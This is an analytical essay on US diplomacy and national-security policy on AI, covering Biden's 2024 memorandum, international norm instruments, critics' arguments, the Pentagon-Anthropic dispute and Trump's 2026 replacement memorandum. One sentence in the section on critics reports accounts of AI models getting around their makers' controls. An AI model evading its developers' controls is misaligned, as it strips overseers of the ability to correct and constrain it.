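The two precedents work very differently. Under the main nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, states accept legal duties and admit inspectors, who can do their job because they look for physical things such as uranium or drums of nerve agent. A model's weights fit on a drive that anyone can copy and hide, so an inspector would have much less to find. The data centres that train the largest models are easier to locate, but Biden did not propose inspecting them.

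Engineers, companies, governments and civil society groups agree on the internet's technical standards without a treaty, and network operators follow them because a network that ignores them cannot exchange data with the others. AI developers have no such incentive, since a chatbot works just as well if its maker skipped the safety tests. A voluntary norm for AI therefore needs another source of pressure, such as customers who refuse to buy untested models.

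Biden's own choice of instruments was closer to the internet precedent, because all of them were voluntary.

### Four aims and a single task

Biden set four aims for American diplomacy on AI:

- Make AI safer, more secure and more trustworthy worldwide.
- Promote democratic values, including human rights and privacy.
- Prevent the misuse of AI in national security.
- Promote equitable access to AI's benefits.

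Biden did not rank these aims, although they can conflict. For example, a developing country might want American AI to modernise its police force. Selling it would widen access to AI, but the police might use it to track opposition politicians.

The section's only order gave the State Department 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to write a strategy for advancing international norms on AI. It had to work with the Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the US mission to the United Nations and the foreign aid agency USAID. The strategy had to cover allies and partners, include guidance on dealing with competitors, and set out an approach to the UN, the G7 group of wealthy democracies and technical organisations.

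Biden wanted the strategy to promote shared definitions as well as norms and standards. Definitions matter because a government can technically comply with an agreement by reading its terms narrowly. For example, if two countries agree to restrict "autonomous weapons" and one counts only weapons that no human can switch off, it can keep deploying the others. Earlier in 2024, the US State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* had accused China of trying to redefine "democracy" and "human rights" in international talks on technology.

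The strategy also had to promote the memorandum's practices for using AI in national security. But Biden gave the department no negotiating goals, new money or deadline for carrying out the strategy, and did not require the department to publish it. The only follow-up was a progress report to the president, due by 21 July 2025 and yearly after that.

### The four instruments

Biden told the department to keep the new norms as consistent as possible with four international texts, none of which is legally binding:

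| Instrument | Date | Backers | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | The seven G7 countries and the EU | Developers of advanced AI |
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | 47, including the EU, by May 2024 | Governments, and anyone who builds or runs AI |
| UN General Assembly resolution A/78/L.49 | March 2024 | All 193 members by consensus, with 123 co-sponsors | Governments |
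| Political Declaration | 2023 | 56 states by December 2024 | Governments and their armed forces |

Under the G7 code, developers should test advanced models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, and protect them from theft. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the code. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a scheme in which companies report how they follow it. The scheme was still active in July 2026, when experts discussed an updated version at a meeting that Brookings summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

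The OECD principles, the oldest of the four, include fairness, transparency and accountability. The United States adopted them during Trump's first term. The principles are voluntary, but such texts can acquire legal force, because the European Union based the definition of AI in its binding AI Act on the OECD's.

The UN resolution has by far the most backers, including China as a co-sponsor, but it covers only civilian AI. The Political Declaration covers military AI. States that endorse it say they will, among other things, train the people who operate such systems, test the systems for their intended uses, and be able to switch off one that behaves in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, neither China nor Russia had endorsed it.

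### Spreading rules already adopted at home

The norms also had to match American domestic rules, including Executive Order 14110 and the budget office's rules for ordinary agencies. Biden adopted rules at home and then tried to persuade other countries to accept similar ones.

Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, explained the method in a December 2024 conversation with Gregory Allen that appears in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). The G7 code is his clearest example. In July 2023 leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, have their models tested before release. Officials based the code on those promises, turning them into a standard for developers everywhere. The G7 released it with Japan's help about three months later, on the day Biden signed his executive order.

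Buchanan called this approach "lead with substance". He argued that the United States had an indispensable role because American companies were building the most advanced models on American-designed chips, but that its diplomats still had to bring concrete proposals. He also had a commercial reason, since companies kept telling the White House that they did not want 50 standards in the United States and 193 around the world.

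The method has advantages. Companies have already agreed that they can follow the rule, and a diplomat who asks another army to test its targeting software can point to an American rule that requires the same. But the method also spreads a rule's weaknesses. For example, the companion framework bans tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights. A government that copied this ban could evade it as easily as an American agency could, by recording a second reason.

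The other risk was that the domestic rules would not last. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a month before the strategy was due, so any official still drafting it in February was under instructions to align international norms with a revoked order.

### Whether the State Department wrote the strategy

No text of the strategy is public, and it is unclear whether the State Department finished one. The department could have complied with the order by sending the White House a classified or internal version. But the deadline fell a month into the second Trump administration, which disagreed with the strategy's purpose and was already dismantling USAID, one of the agencies that had to help write it.

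The department's 2024 cyberspace strategy gives some idea of what its diplomats might have written. Its central idea was "digital solidarity", meaning that countries help one another recover from cyberattacks, build their skills and agree on compatible rules. The department admitted that progress in international bodies was often slow, but it still wanted American officials to take part because adversaries might otherwise "fill the void" and shape technology against American interests.

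Trump's replacement memorandum of June 2026 cancelled the order and contains no section on global norms. The White House instead ordered a strategy on allies, for which the intelligence agencies must study foreign technology and foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. This adds intelligence work to the approach in Biden's order, which gave American diplomats the task of shaping foreign rules on AI.

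### The network of AI safety institutes

The Biden administration took one large international step in its remaining weeks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were the European Commission and government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member.

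The Commerce and State departments co-hosted the meeting, and the United States became the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The members chose three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessments for the most advanced systems. Buchanan hoped they would agree on technical standards, which would help American companies as well as safety.

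The memorandum contributed only a little to the network's creation, since several of the governments had agreed to cooperate on safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, five months before Biden signed the memorandum. But the launch fitted the memorandum's aims well, because the American AI Safety Institute could offer other countries the testing methods it was developing at home.

The network has survived, but with less American leadership. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. Britain became the network's coordinator.

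In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they had just completed their first joint guidance, written for independent organisations that test AI. The guidance explains how to choose a benchmark, how to bring out a model's full abilities, and how to keep settings and scoring consistent so that results can be compared.

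Consistency was a problem in the American and British tests of 2024, when the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did noticeably worse on a machine-learning test in the second round than in the first. If testers in Seoul and London use the same settings, a difference between their results is more likely to reflect the models.

Individual members have also written about problems they have not solved. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product, such as a customer service agent with access to a company's files, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute argued that testers should publish as much as they can and hold back only details that would help someone misuse a model or cheat on a test. The American centre, still a member, had however stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

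The network is the most durable result of Biden's diplomacy on AI safety, but it produces advice on measurement, which no government or company has to follow. The advice also doesn't cover what anyone should do about a model that fails a test. The network plans to work next on AI agents.

### Chengeta's case for binding treaties

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, wrote in Just Security that voluntary norms were useful first steps but should not be the final solution. He saw a gap in the law on military AI that only binding treaties could fill, and wanted the United States to lead work on them. He suggested a framework convention, which is a treaty that sets general principles, and separate binding protocols on particular technologies such as autonomous weapons. This design can help when countries disagree, because a state may accept the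 principles before it is ready for every protocol.

Chengeta also thought the American approach drew on too little of international law. He wrote that the Political Declaration deals only with the law of war, which governs how armies fight. He wanted equal attention to human rights, criminal and environmental law, and to the rules on when a state may use force at all.

The last of these matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a warning system misreads a neighbour's military exercise as the start of an invasion, and a president orders a strike in self-defence. The strike might hit only military targets and spare civilians, as the law of war requires, but it may still be illegal because the neighbour was not attacking. A declaration limited to the law of war would not cover the most important mistake, which was misreading the exercise.

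Chengeta also objected to the declaration's promise to "minimize unintended bias". He argued that human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, and that the test should be whether a system discriminates unlawfully, whatever its makers intended. This criticism also applies to the companion framework, whose ban on discrimination covered only uses where an agency meant to discriminate.

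He was less accurate when he wrote that the memorandum did not mention specific branches of international law. That is true of section 5, but in section 4.2 Biden required agencies to follow humanitarian law (the law of war) and human rights law in their own use of AI. The State Department could have used that wording as a starting point for a broader international norm.

### The case for norms without legal force

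Speed is the main argument for voluntary norms. Allen pointed out at the CSIS event that a UN group of experts on autonomous weapons had spent ten years without agreeing on a definition, let alone a ban, while the Biden administration persuaded 56 countries to endorse its declaration on its first attempt. Buchanan replied that many governments felt pressure to act quickly.

This comparison is too favorable to the declaration, though. The UN talks include Russia and other military powers, work by consensus and covered a possible ban. The United States invited countries to support a text that required little of them, and those that disliked it did not join. A treaty negotiated only among willing countries would also have been quicker than the UN talks.

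Another argument for political declarations is that a US president can endorse one alone but needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Military AI also changes quickly. A treaty from 2019 might not have covered language models that help to choose targets, and amending it could have taken years, whereas the OECD's members revised their AI principles within five.

Binding law also does not guarantee compliance. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. A treaty on military software might be just as hard to check, because an engineer could remove a required human approval step with an update after inspectors had left.

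Voluntary norms work best where states have their own reasons to comply. An army that trains its operators and tests its targeting software will usually fight better, so it needs little outside pressure to take these steps. Norms are much weaker where breaking them brings an advantage. If a drone that waits for human approval loses to one that does not, a commander will be tempted to remove the approval step, and a promise without legal force may not prevent that. Chengeta's argument for treaties is strongest for weapons that fight better without human approval.

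The United States had signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights in September 2024. The treaty does not fill the gap Chengeta described, because it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt their national security work.

### Drexel on what developing countries want

Bill Drexel of CNAS made nearly the opposite complaint in Just Security. He thought the United States talked too much about norms, standards and risks, and did too little to help other countries, especially poorer ones, build their own AI. China was presenting itself as the partner that would supply skills, infrastructure and working systems. Drexel warned that this could eventually give China more influence over those norms.

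In section 5 of the memorandum, Biden made equitable access to AI one of four aims, but he did not order anyone to build data centres abroad, train foreign engineers or pay for computing power. In January 2025 his administration limited how many advanced chips most countries, including Kenya, could buy.

Later evidence also suggests that many governments share Drexel's priorities. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers consulted governments and other groups. According to Brookings, governments gave top priority to help with building their own capacity, while nearly all the other groups ranked safety first.

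China has tried to meet this demand. At a conference in Shanghai that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries mainly by releasing models that anyone can download. Those releases still support Drexel's argument, because a developer in Nairobi can use a free model immediately, unlike a declaration.

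Trump has moved in the direction Drexel recommended, with less talk of norms and more exports. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026 that America wanted to help other countries adopt AI, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He said sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology without waiting to build all of it at home.

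The State Department also leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. It planned to spend between $1 million and $50 million on each of three projects, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. Faster shipping helps chip buyers but does not train engineers or build data centres in poor countries. The Brookings participants questioned what the initiative had to offer and reported that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after Washington delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

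### American policy from Paris to the Security Council

The new administration showed its position ten days before the strategy was due. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry, as Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* reported a year later. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

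Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) listed the UN, the OECD and the G7 among the bodies that had proposed rules or strategies for AI. According to the plan, too many of these efforts involved burdensome regulation, vague "codes of conduct" or standards shaped by Chinese companies. The best-known code from these bodies was the G7's, which American officials had based on promises by American companies.

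The plan directed the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in these organisations to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence. It did not call for leaving them. It also called for a global AI alliance, mainly to persuade allies to match American export controls. Three days later, China published its own plan for global governance, which emphasised collaboration and inclusion, according to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?*.

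Kratsios was blunter in New Delhi in 2026, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that a focus on speculative risks protected established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He has a point about compulsory testing, which a giant company can afford more easily than a start-up. But his argument is weak against the texts Biden chose, since none of them imposed compulsory tests and the G7 code applied only to developers of advanced systems.

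In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The administration had not yet decided how to work with them.

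Later that month Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. He urged governments to treat AI as a source of growth before considering restrictions, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement along these lines. Trump's officials, like Biden's with the Political Declaration, were using a non-binding text to spread an American approach, but with a different message.

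At the UN in September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said the leading countries must share information about new dangers, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios repeated this at the Security Council the next day and added that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

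At the same session, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged countries to cooperate on AI's risks, while Kratsios told governments to regulate AI for their own people, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). National rules can deal with many harms, such as bias in a hiring tool, but they are less useful when an AI agent in one country breaks into computers in another, because the victim's government cannot regulate the developer.

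China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while the United States blocks any such system, and the position appeals to the developing countries that Drexel feared Washington would lose.

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. His agreement with Xi that autumn on a safety channel is close to the modest exchange of technical practices that *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended. Two governments can set up such a channel faster than 193 can agree on a text. But the other 191 have no say in what it covers, and they may not hear about a dangerous incident unless Washington or Beijing chooses to tell them.

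## Deadlines, the change of president and the replacement of June 2026

Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before the 2024 presidential election and left office 88 days after signing it. The deadlines for its tasks ranged from 30 to 540 days, so nearly all of those tasks fell to an administration that had no part in writing them.

### The calendar

*The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI*, a paper by Georgetown University students and alumni in Georgetown Security Studies Review, counts 30 directives with explicit deadlines. Only two fell due while Biden was president. The companion framework also gave agencies 60 days to appoint Chief AI Officers and set up governance boards.

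| Days after signing | Date | Dated tasks in the memorandum | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | 1 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | 1 | Coordination group of Chief AI Officers |
| 60 | 23 December 2024 | None (framework only) | Chief AI Officers and governance boards |
| 88 | 20 January 2025 | None | Trump takes office |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | 3 | Review of intelligence priorities, talks on visas |
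| 120 | 21 February 2025 | 4 | Strategy on international norms, classified cyber tests |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | 2 | Study of joint AI work with allies |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | 10 | AISI's model tests, departments' guidance on safeguards |
| 210 to 240 | 22 May to 21 June 2025 | 3 | Advice on purchasing rules |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | 4 | First yearly progress reports |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | 1 | Coordination group's first report |
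| 540 | 17 April 2026 | 1 | Guidance on biological and chemical research done on computers |

The two tasks due in Biden's term only required setting up committees. The working group on buying AI had to exist by November 2024, but its advice was not due until May 2025. Some officials worked ahead of schedule. AISI published its results for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and Avril Haines signed the intelligence agencies' directive on AI three days before Biden left office.

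The three-month delay in signing made the problem worse by moving nine tasks from Biden's officials to Trump's. If Biden had signed on 26 July 2024, the deadline for the draft, 11 of the 30 tasks would have fallen due in his term, including the strategy on international norms and the study of joint work with allies.

### The coordination group and the yearly reports

Biden created an AI National Security Coordination Group to bring the agencies' policies closer together. Its members were the Chief AI Officers of 11 departments and agencies, including State, Defense, Energy, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The officers from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) co-chaired it.

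The group was supposed to look for common ways to approve, buy, use and test AI on national security systems. For example, if the CIA spends six months checking that a language model is safe to run on a top-secret network, the Defense Intelligence Agency may have to repeat the work before it can use the same model. A common procedure would let the Defense Intelligence Agency rely on the CIA's results.

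However, Biden asked the group only to "consider ways to harmonize" policies, and gave it no power to make agencies adopt them. The group also had to form 15 days before the framework's deadline for appointing the Chief AI Officers who would sit on it, so an agency without one had to make the appointment early or miss the group's start.

The group had until 22 January 2025 to set up a committee on hiring AI specialists. That committee had to send a representative to a talent task force created under Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked on 20 January.

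Section 6 of the memorandum also required yearly reports for at least five years. The heads of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy, ODNI, the US mission to the United Nations and USAID each had to give the president a detailed account of what they had done on each of their tasks, with a plan for further action. Four intelligence agencies had to send their own reports to ODNI, which had to attach them in full and so could not leave out a problem reported by the National Security Agency, for example.

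The first reports were due in July 2025, by which time Trump had largely dismantled USAID. The second would have been due in July 2026, six weeks after he cancelled the memorandum. Reporting was meant to continue until at least 2030, but the offices and the coordination group could have produced no more than one required report each. Biden did not require anyone to publish the reports, and it is not publicly known whether the agencies wrote them.

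### Sixteen months under Trump

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted over 100 requirements for agencies in Executive Order 14110. Executive Order 14148 did not revoke NSM-25, but in it Trump told his National Security Adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

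Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. The review left officials free to keep what they found useful, so Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, overstates the order by describing it as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI.

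NSM-25 was an obvious candidate for both reviews because, according to its first sentence, it carries out subsection 4.8 of the revoked order. Yet it stayed in force for 501 days under Trump, more than five times as long as under Biden. The White House did not explain the delay. Perhaps officials saw no urgency, because much of the memorandum matched Trump's aims, such as faster purchasing, more data centres and better protection against spies.

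The memorandum still formally bound the agencies during those 16 months, but parts of it no longer made sense. It used definitions from Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked, and directed diplomats to promote norms that matched that order.

The framework was easier to adapt. The Deputies Committee could have rewritten it to match the new rules that Trump's budget office issued for ordinary agencies in 2025, but no revised version is public.

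ODNI kept the references to NSM-25 when it amended Haines's directive, and AISI's successor continued to test models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, provides the fullest evidence about the Pentagon. It examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making its AI safe, lawful and trustworthy. The programme is older than NSM-25 but covers many of the same subjects, including testing and oversight.

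The auditors found that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten positions. The council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In that period, 26 of the memorandum's 30 deadlines passed.

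Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors they had problems during the break that closer collaboration could have eased. The office said it had been busy with other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI and contributing to government-wide material on managing AI risks. Biden may have ordered some of that work. The audit shows that the Pentagon had too few people working on safeguards, but not that it ignored the memorandum.

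The Pentagon also changed its definition of responsible AI, which in its January 2026 strategy, according to GAO, meant using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. The programme had begun with ethical limits on the military's own use of AI, but the Pentagon was now objecting to limits set by its AI suppliers. The change did not contradict NSM-25, because Biden had given companies no right to restrict the government's use of their models.

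In April 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, said the new text describes a future shift from systems in which a human starts an action to systems in which AI starts it and a human monitors. Today an officer might pick a building and ask software to plan a strike on it. In the future, the software could start the process itself, and the officer would have to catch a mistake in time.

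The doctrine also says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI did not select or strike targets by itself.

The framework did not prevent the Pentagon from planning for such systems. Its list of high-impact uses omitted target selection, and it left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. The revision is therefore far better evidence of the limits of Biden's rules than of the military disregarding them.

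Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to create a standard way of assessing AI models, with closer checks for riskier uses, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group ARI. Because Congress set this requirement in statute, Trump could not cancel it along with NSM-25.

### The Anthropic dispute and the vendor clause

The replacement memorandum came about three months after the Pentagon's contract talks with Anthropic broke down over the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and, according to Klare, insisted that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its own use of AI products. In September 2026 the dispute was still in federal court, and many federal agencies were still using Anthropic's Claude in some form.

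In his half of the article with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen separated the dispute over who controls an AI system once the military is using it from the dispute over what the military may lawfully do with it. Both sides had a reasonable concern. A commander cannot plan an operation around software that its maker might switch off. But an AI company may know better than a commander how often its model makes mistakes, and a use can be lawful even if the model is too unreliable for it.

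Trump settled the question of control in the government's favour. In section 2(c) of the replacement memorandum, the White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can do any of the following to an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval:

- prevent its use;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it.

The rule on modifications has a safety benefit. Companies often update models on their own servers, and an agency's tests of one version may not apply to the next. If the company has to ask before updating a model, the agency can repeat the tests. But an urgent repair may also have to wait for approval.

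Trump added a penalty in section 3(b). Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also covers subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract "for default", which treats the company as having failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The White House probably intended that, but the wording is less clear. A company that asks for a ban on surveillance during negotiations has not disabled anything. It is also unclear whether a company "prevents use" if it trains a model to refuse certain requests and openly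 sells it with those refusals. Officials will have to decide how many such cases make a pattern.

Trump's rules allow an agency head to make an exception for up to a year, if national security requires it, so that the agency can keep buying from a company it would otherwise have to drop. The agency head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days. Biden's framework had similar waivers, but they excused agencies from safeguards.

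The White House said in its fact sheet that NSM-25 had "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The text of NSM-25 does not support this, since Biden's orders on purchasing were meant to bring in more suppliers. The Pentagon did come to depend on Claude for classified work, but Trump was president for most of that time. A fairer criticism is that Biden's orders on competition had produced too little by the time the dispute began.

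In the other half of the article, Michael Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The exceptions clause lets officials avoid that loss if they are willing to defend the exception to the White House.

### The two memoranda compared

Trump's memorandum is much narrower than Biden's. He addressed it to 15 officials, compared with Biden's 26, and left out the Commerce Department, which runs the government's centre for testing frontier models and enforces export controls. He also left out the ambassador to the United Nations and the head of the National Science Foundation. The budget office and the government's personnel agency have large roles, because most of the orders concern how security agencies buy AI, run it and hire people who understand it.

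| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead in AI, use it with safeguards and shape international rules | Speed up the use of AI by security agencies |
| Prohibited uses | Nine purposes, in the framework | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Safeguards | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | A new governance policy, due in 90 days |
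| Suppliers' limits on use | No rule | No power to block or change a system without approval |
| Testing | AISI tests models before release, agencies test what they use | Security agencies write standard test methods and build a test range |
| Allies | Study of joint development and use | Strategy for sharing findings about foreign AI |
| International norms | Strategy due in 120 days | None |

#### Prohibited uses and safeguards

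Trump's ban on censorship is broader than Biden's in one way, because Biden banned only "unlawfully" suppressing free speech. But Trump did not define censorship or ideological bias, and he dropped the specific bans on inferring a person's religion or politics from biometric data and on letting AI decide asylum claims. He also dropped the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions, although the separate policy behind it survives.

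The replacement memorandum does not mention discrimination or human rights. Its technical standard is that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These qualities are useful but mostly describe whether a system does what its operators want. The watchlist tool that wrongly flags 9,999 travellers to find 90 real threats could meet all four if the agency had accepted that error rate in advance. Biden's framework also required the agency to consider whether the benefits justified the harm and check whether the errors fell more heavily on one group.

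The new governance policy could restore some of these checks. Trump told the head of the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for such systems, to write it. The policy must be consistent, as far as appropriate, with M-25-21, the 2025 memorandum that replaced the budget office's earlier rules for ordinary agencies. M-25-21 still requires minimum safeguards for a category of high-impact AI. Biden also modelled his framework on the rules for ordinary agencies, so the new policy may end up closer to his than the White House's criticism suggests.

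#### Testing

Under Biden, security agencies already had to test the AI systems they planned to use, which AISI's charter did not cover. This qualifies Nguyen's claim that Trump brought testing inside the security agencies after Biden had sent the testing of frontier models to a civilian standards body.

Trump wants the agencies to use common test methods, written by the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, and to share a test range. This improves on Biden's framework, which let each agency decide how accurate its tools had to be.

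#### Theft, allies and norms

Trump also gave agencies clearer orders on protecting American AI. Biden had promised companies "appropriate" help against foreign spies without saying who would provide it. Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The agencies may share intelligence about threats and help to vet staff and secure data centres.

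The partnerships also cover distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the White House had accused China in April of doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights, which were the focus of Biden's orders.

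The only order on allies in Trump's June 2026 replacement calls for a State Department strategy on foreign AI that poses a threat, and sets no deadline for it. The replacement drops Biden's study of building AI with allies and his section on international governance.

### How critics read the change

The privacy group EPIC saw the replacement as removing guardrails. It said that Trump's memorandum supported rights only in words and gave agencies little information on how to protect them. EPIC also objected to a passage about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens too. The wording could mislead an official who handles data about a permanent resident. But the same section requires agencies to follow the Constitution, and a president cannot narrow constitutional rights by memorandum.

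Nguyen and Horowitz, both fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), were more positive. Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in policy. He pointed to the principle that commanders remain responsible for how their forces use AI, which both presidents endorsed and experts from both parties had long supported. But he trusted the White House's promises of accountability less than he would the same promises from another administration, because he thought this one had spent 18 months acting as though nothing limited executive power. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the main elements into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

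In the Arms Control Association's journal, Klare described the memorandum and Trump's order of 2 June on testing models' hacking abilities as a turn towards caution from the hands-off policy of 2025. He attributed the change to the dispute with Anthropic, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and reports of AI models getting around their makers' controls.

These judgements differ partly because EPIC compared the memorandum with Biden's framework, while Klare compared it with Trump's earlier policy. Klare is right that Trump had become more willing to demand testing, but most of Klare's evidence of caution concerns dangerous models and unreliable suppliers. EPIC's reading is more accurate for a protester or visa applicant whom an agency might wrongly flag, at least until the new governance policy appears.

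Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) supports EPIC on enforcement. It calls the civil liberties commitments unusually clear but finds no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce them. The governance policy is supposed to include reporting requirements, which might fill the gap. The memorandum itself requires agency heads to tell the White House in writing if they keep a contract with a disfavoured company, but it sets no comparable duty if their staff use AI for unlawful surveillance.

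### The follow-up policies

Trump left most of the details to documents that agencies had to finish within 90 or 120 days:

- **By 3 September 2026:** the governance policy, an updated Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, a classified annex, and a plan for giving security agencies enough computing power.
- **By 3 October 2026:** new purchasing procedures, the partnerships with companies, shared exchanges of data and models, a training curriculum, a reserve of outside AI experts, a joint strategy on managing AI risks, and the standard test methods.

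No published version of any of these policies is known as of early December 2026. Some may exist in secret, since the annex is classified by design and Trump required publication of the test methods only "where appropriate".

The delay matters most for the governance policy, because Trump cancelled the old rules immediately but ordered the new ones for later. He rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing the guidance. The phrase clearly covers Biden's framework, but less clearly the rules that departments wrote to implement it. The Department of Homeland Security seems to have thought that its own directive survived, since it amended the directive in September to let its Chief AI Officer waive prohibitions. An official at another agency may have no public rule to consult on whether a watchlist tool still needs an independent evaluation.

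ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) presented reorganisations at the CIA and the National Security Agency as responses to the memorandum. The CIA created an office as a single point of contact for companies, and the office had already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The National Security Agency planned a new AI centre, to be fully operational in January 2027. Reorganisations of this size usually take longer than three months to plan, so the memorandum may have encouraged them more than it caused them.

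The Pentagon has also moved ahead on autonomous weapons without a new public version of Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the last known update to January 2023. On 30 September 2026, nearly four weeks after the new version was due, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a plan to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The next day the Army's acting secretary ordered faster work on autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (weapons such as artillery and missiles), with the first due in the field by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.
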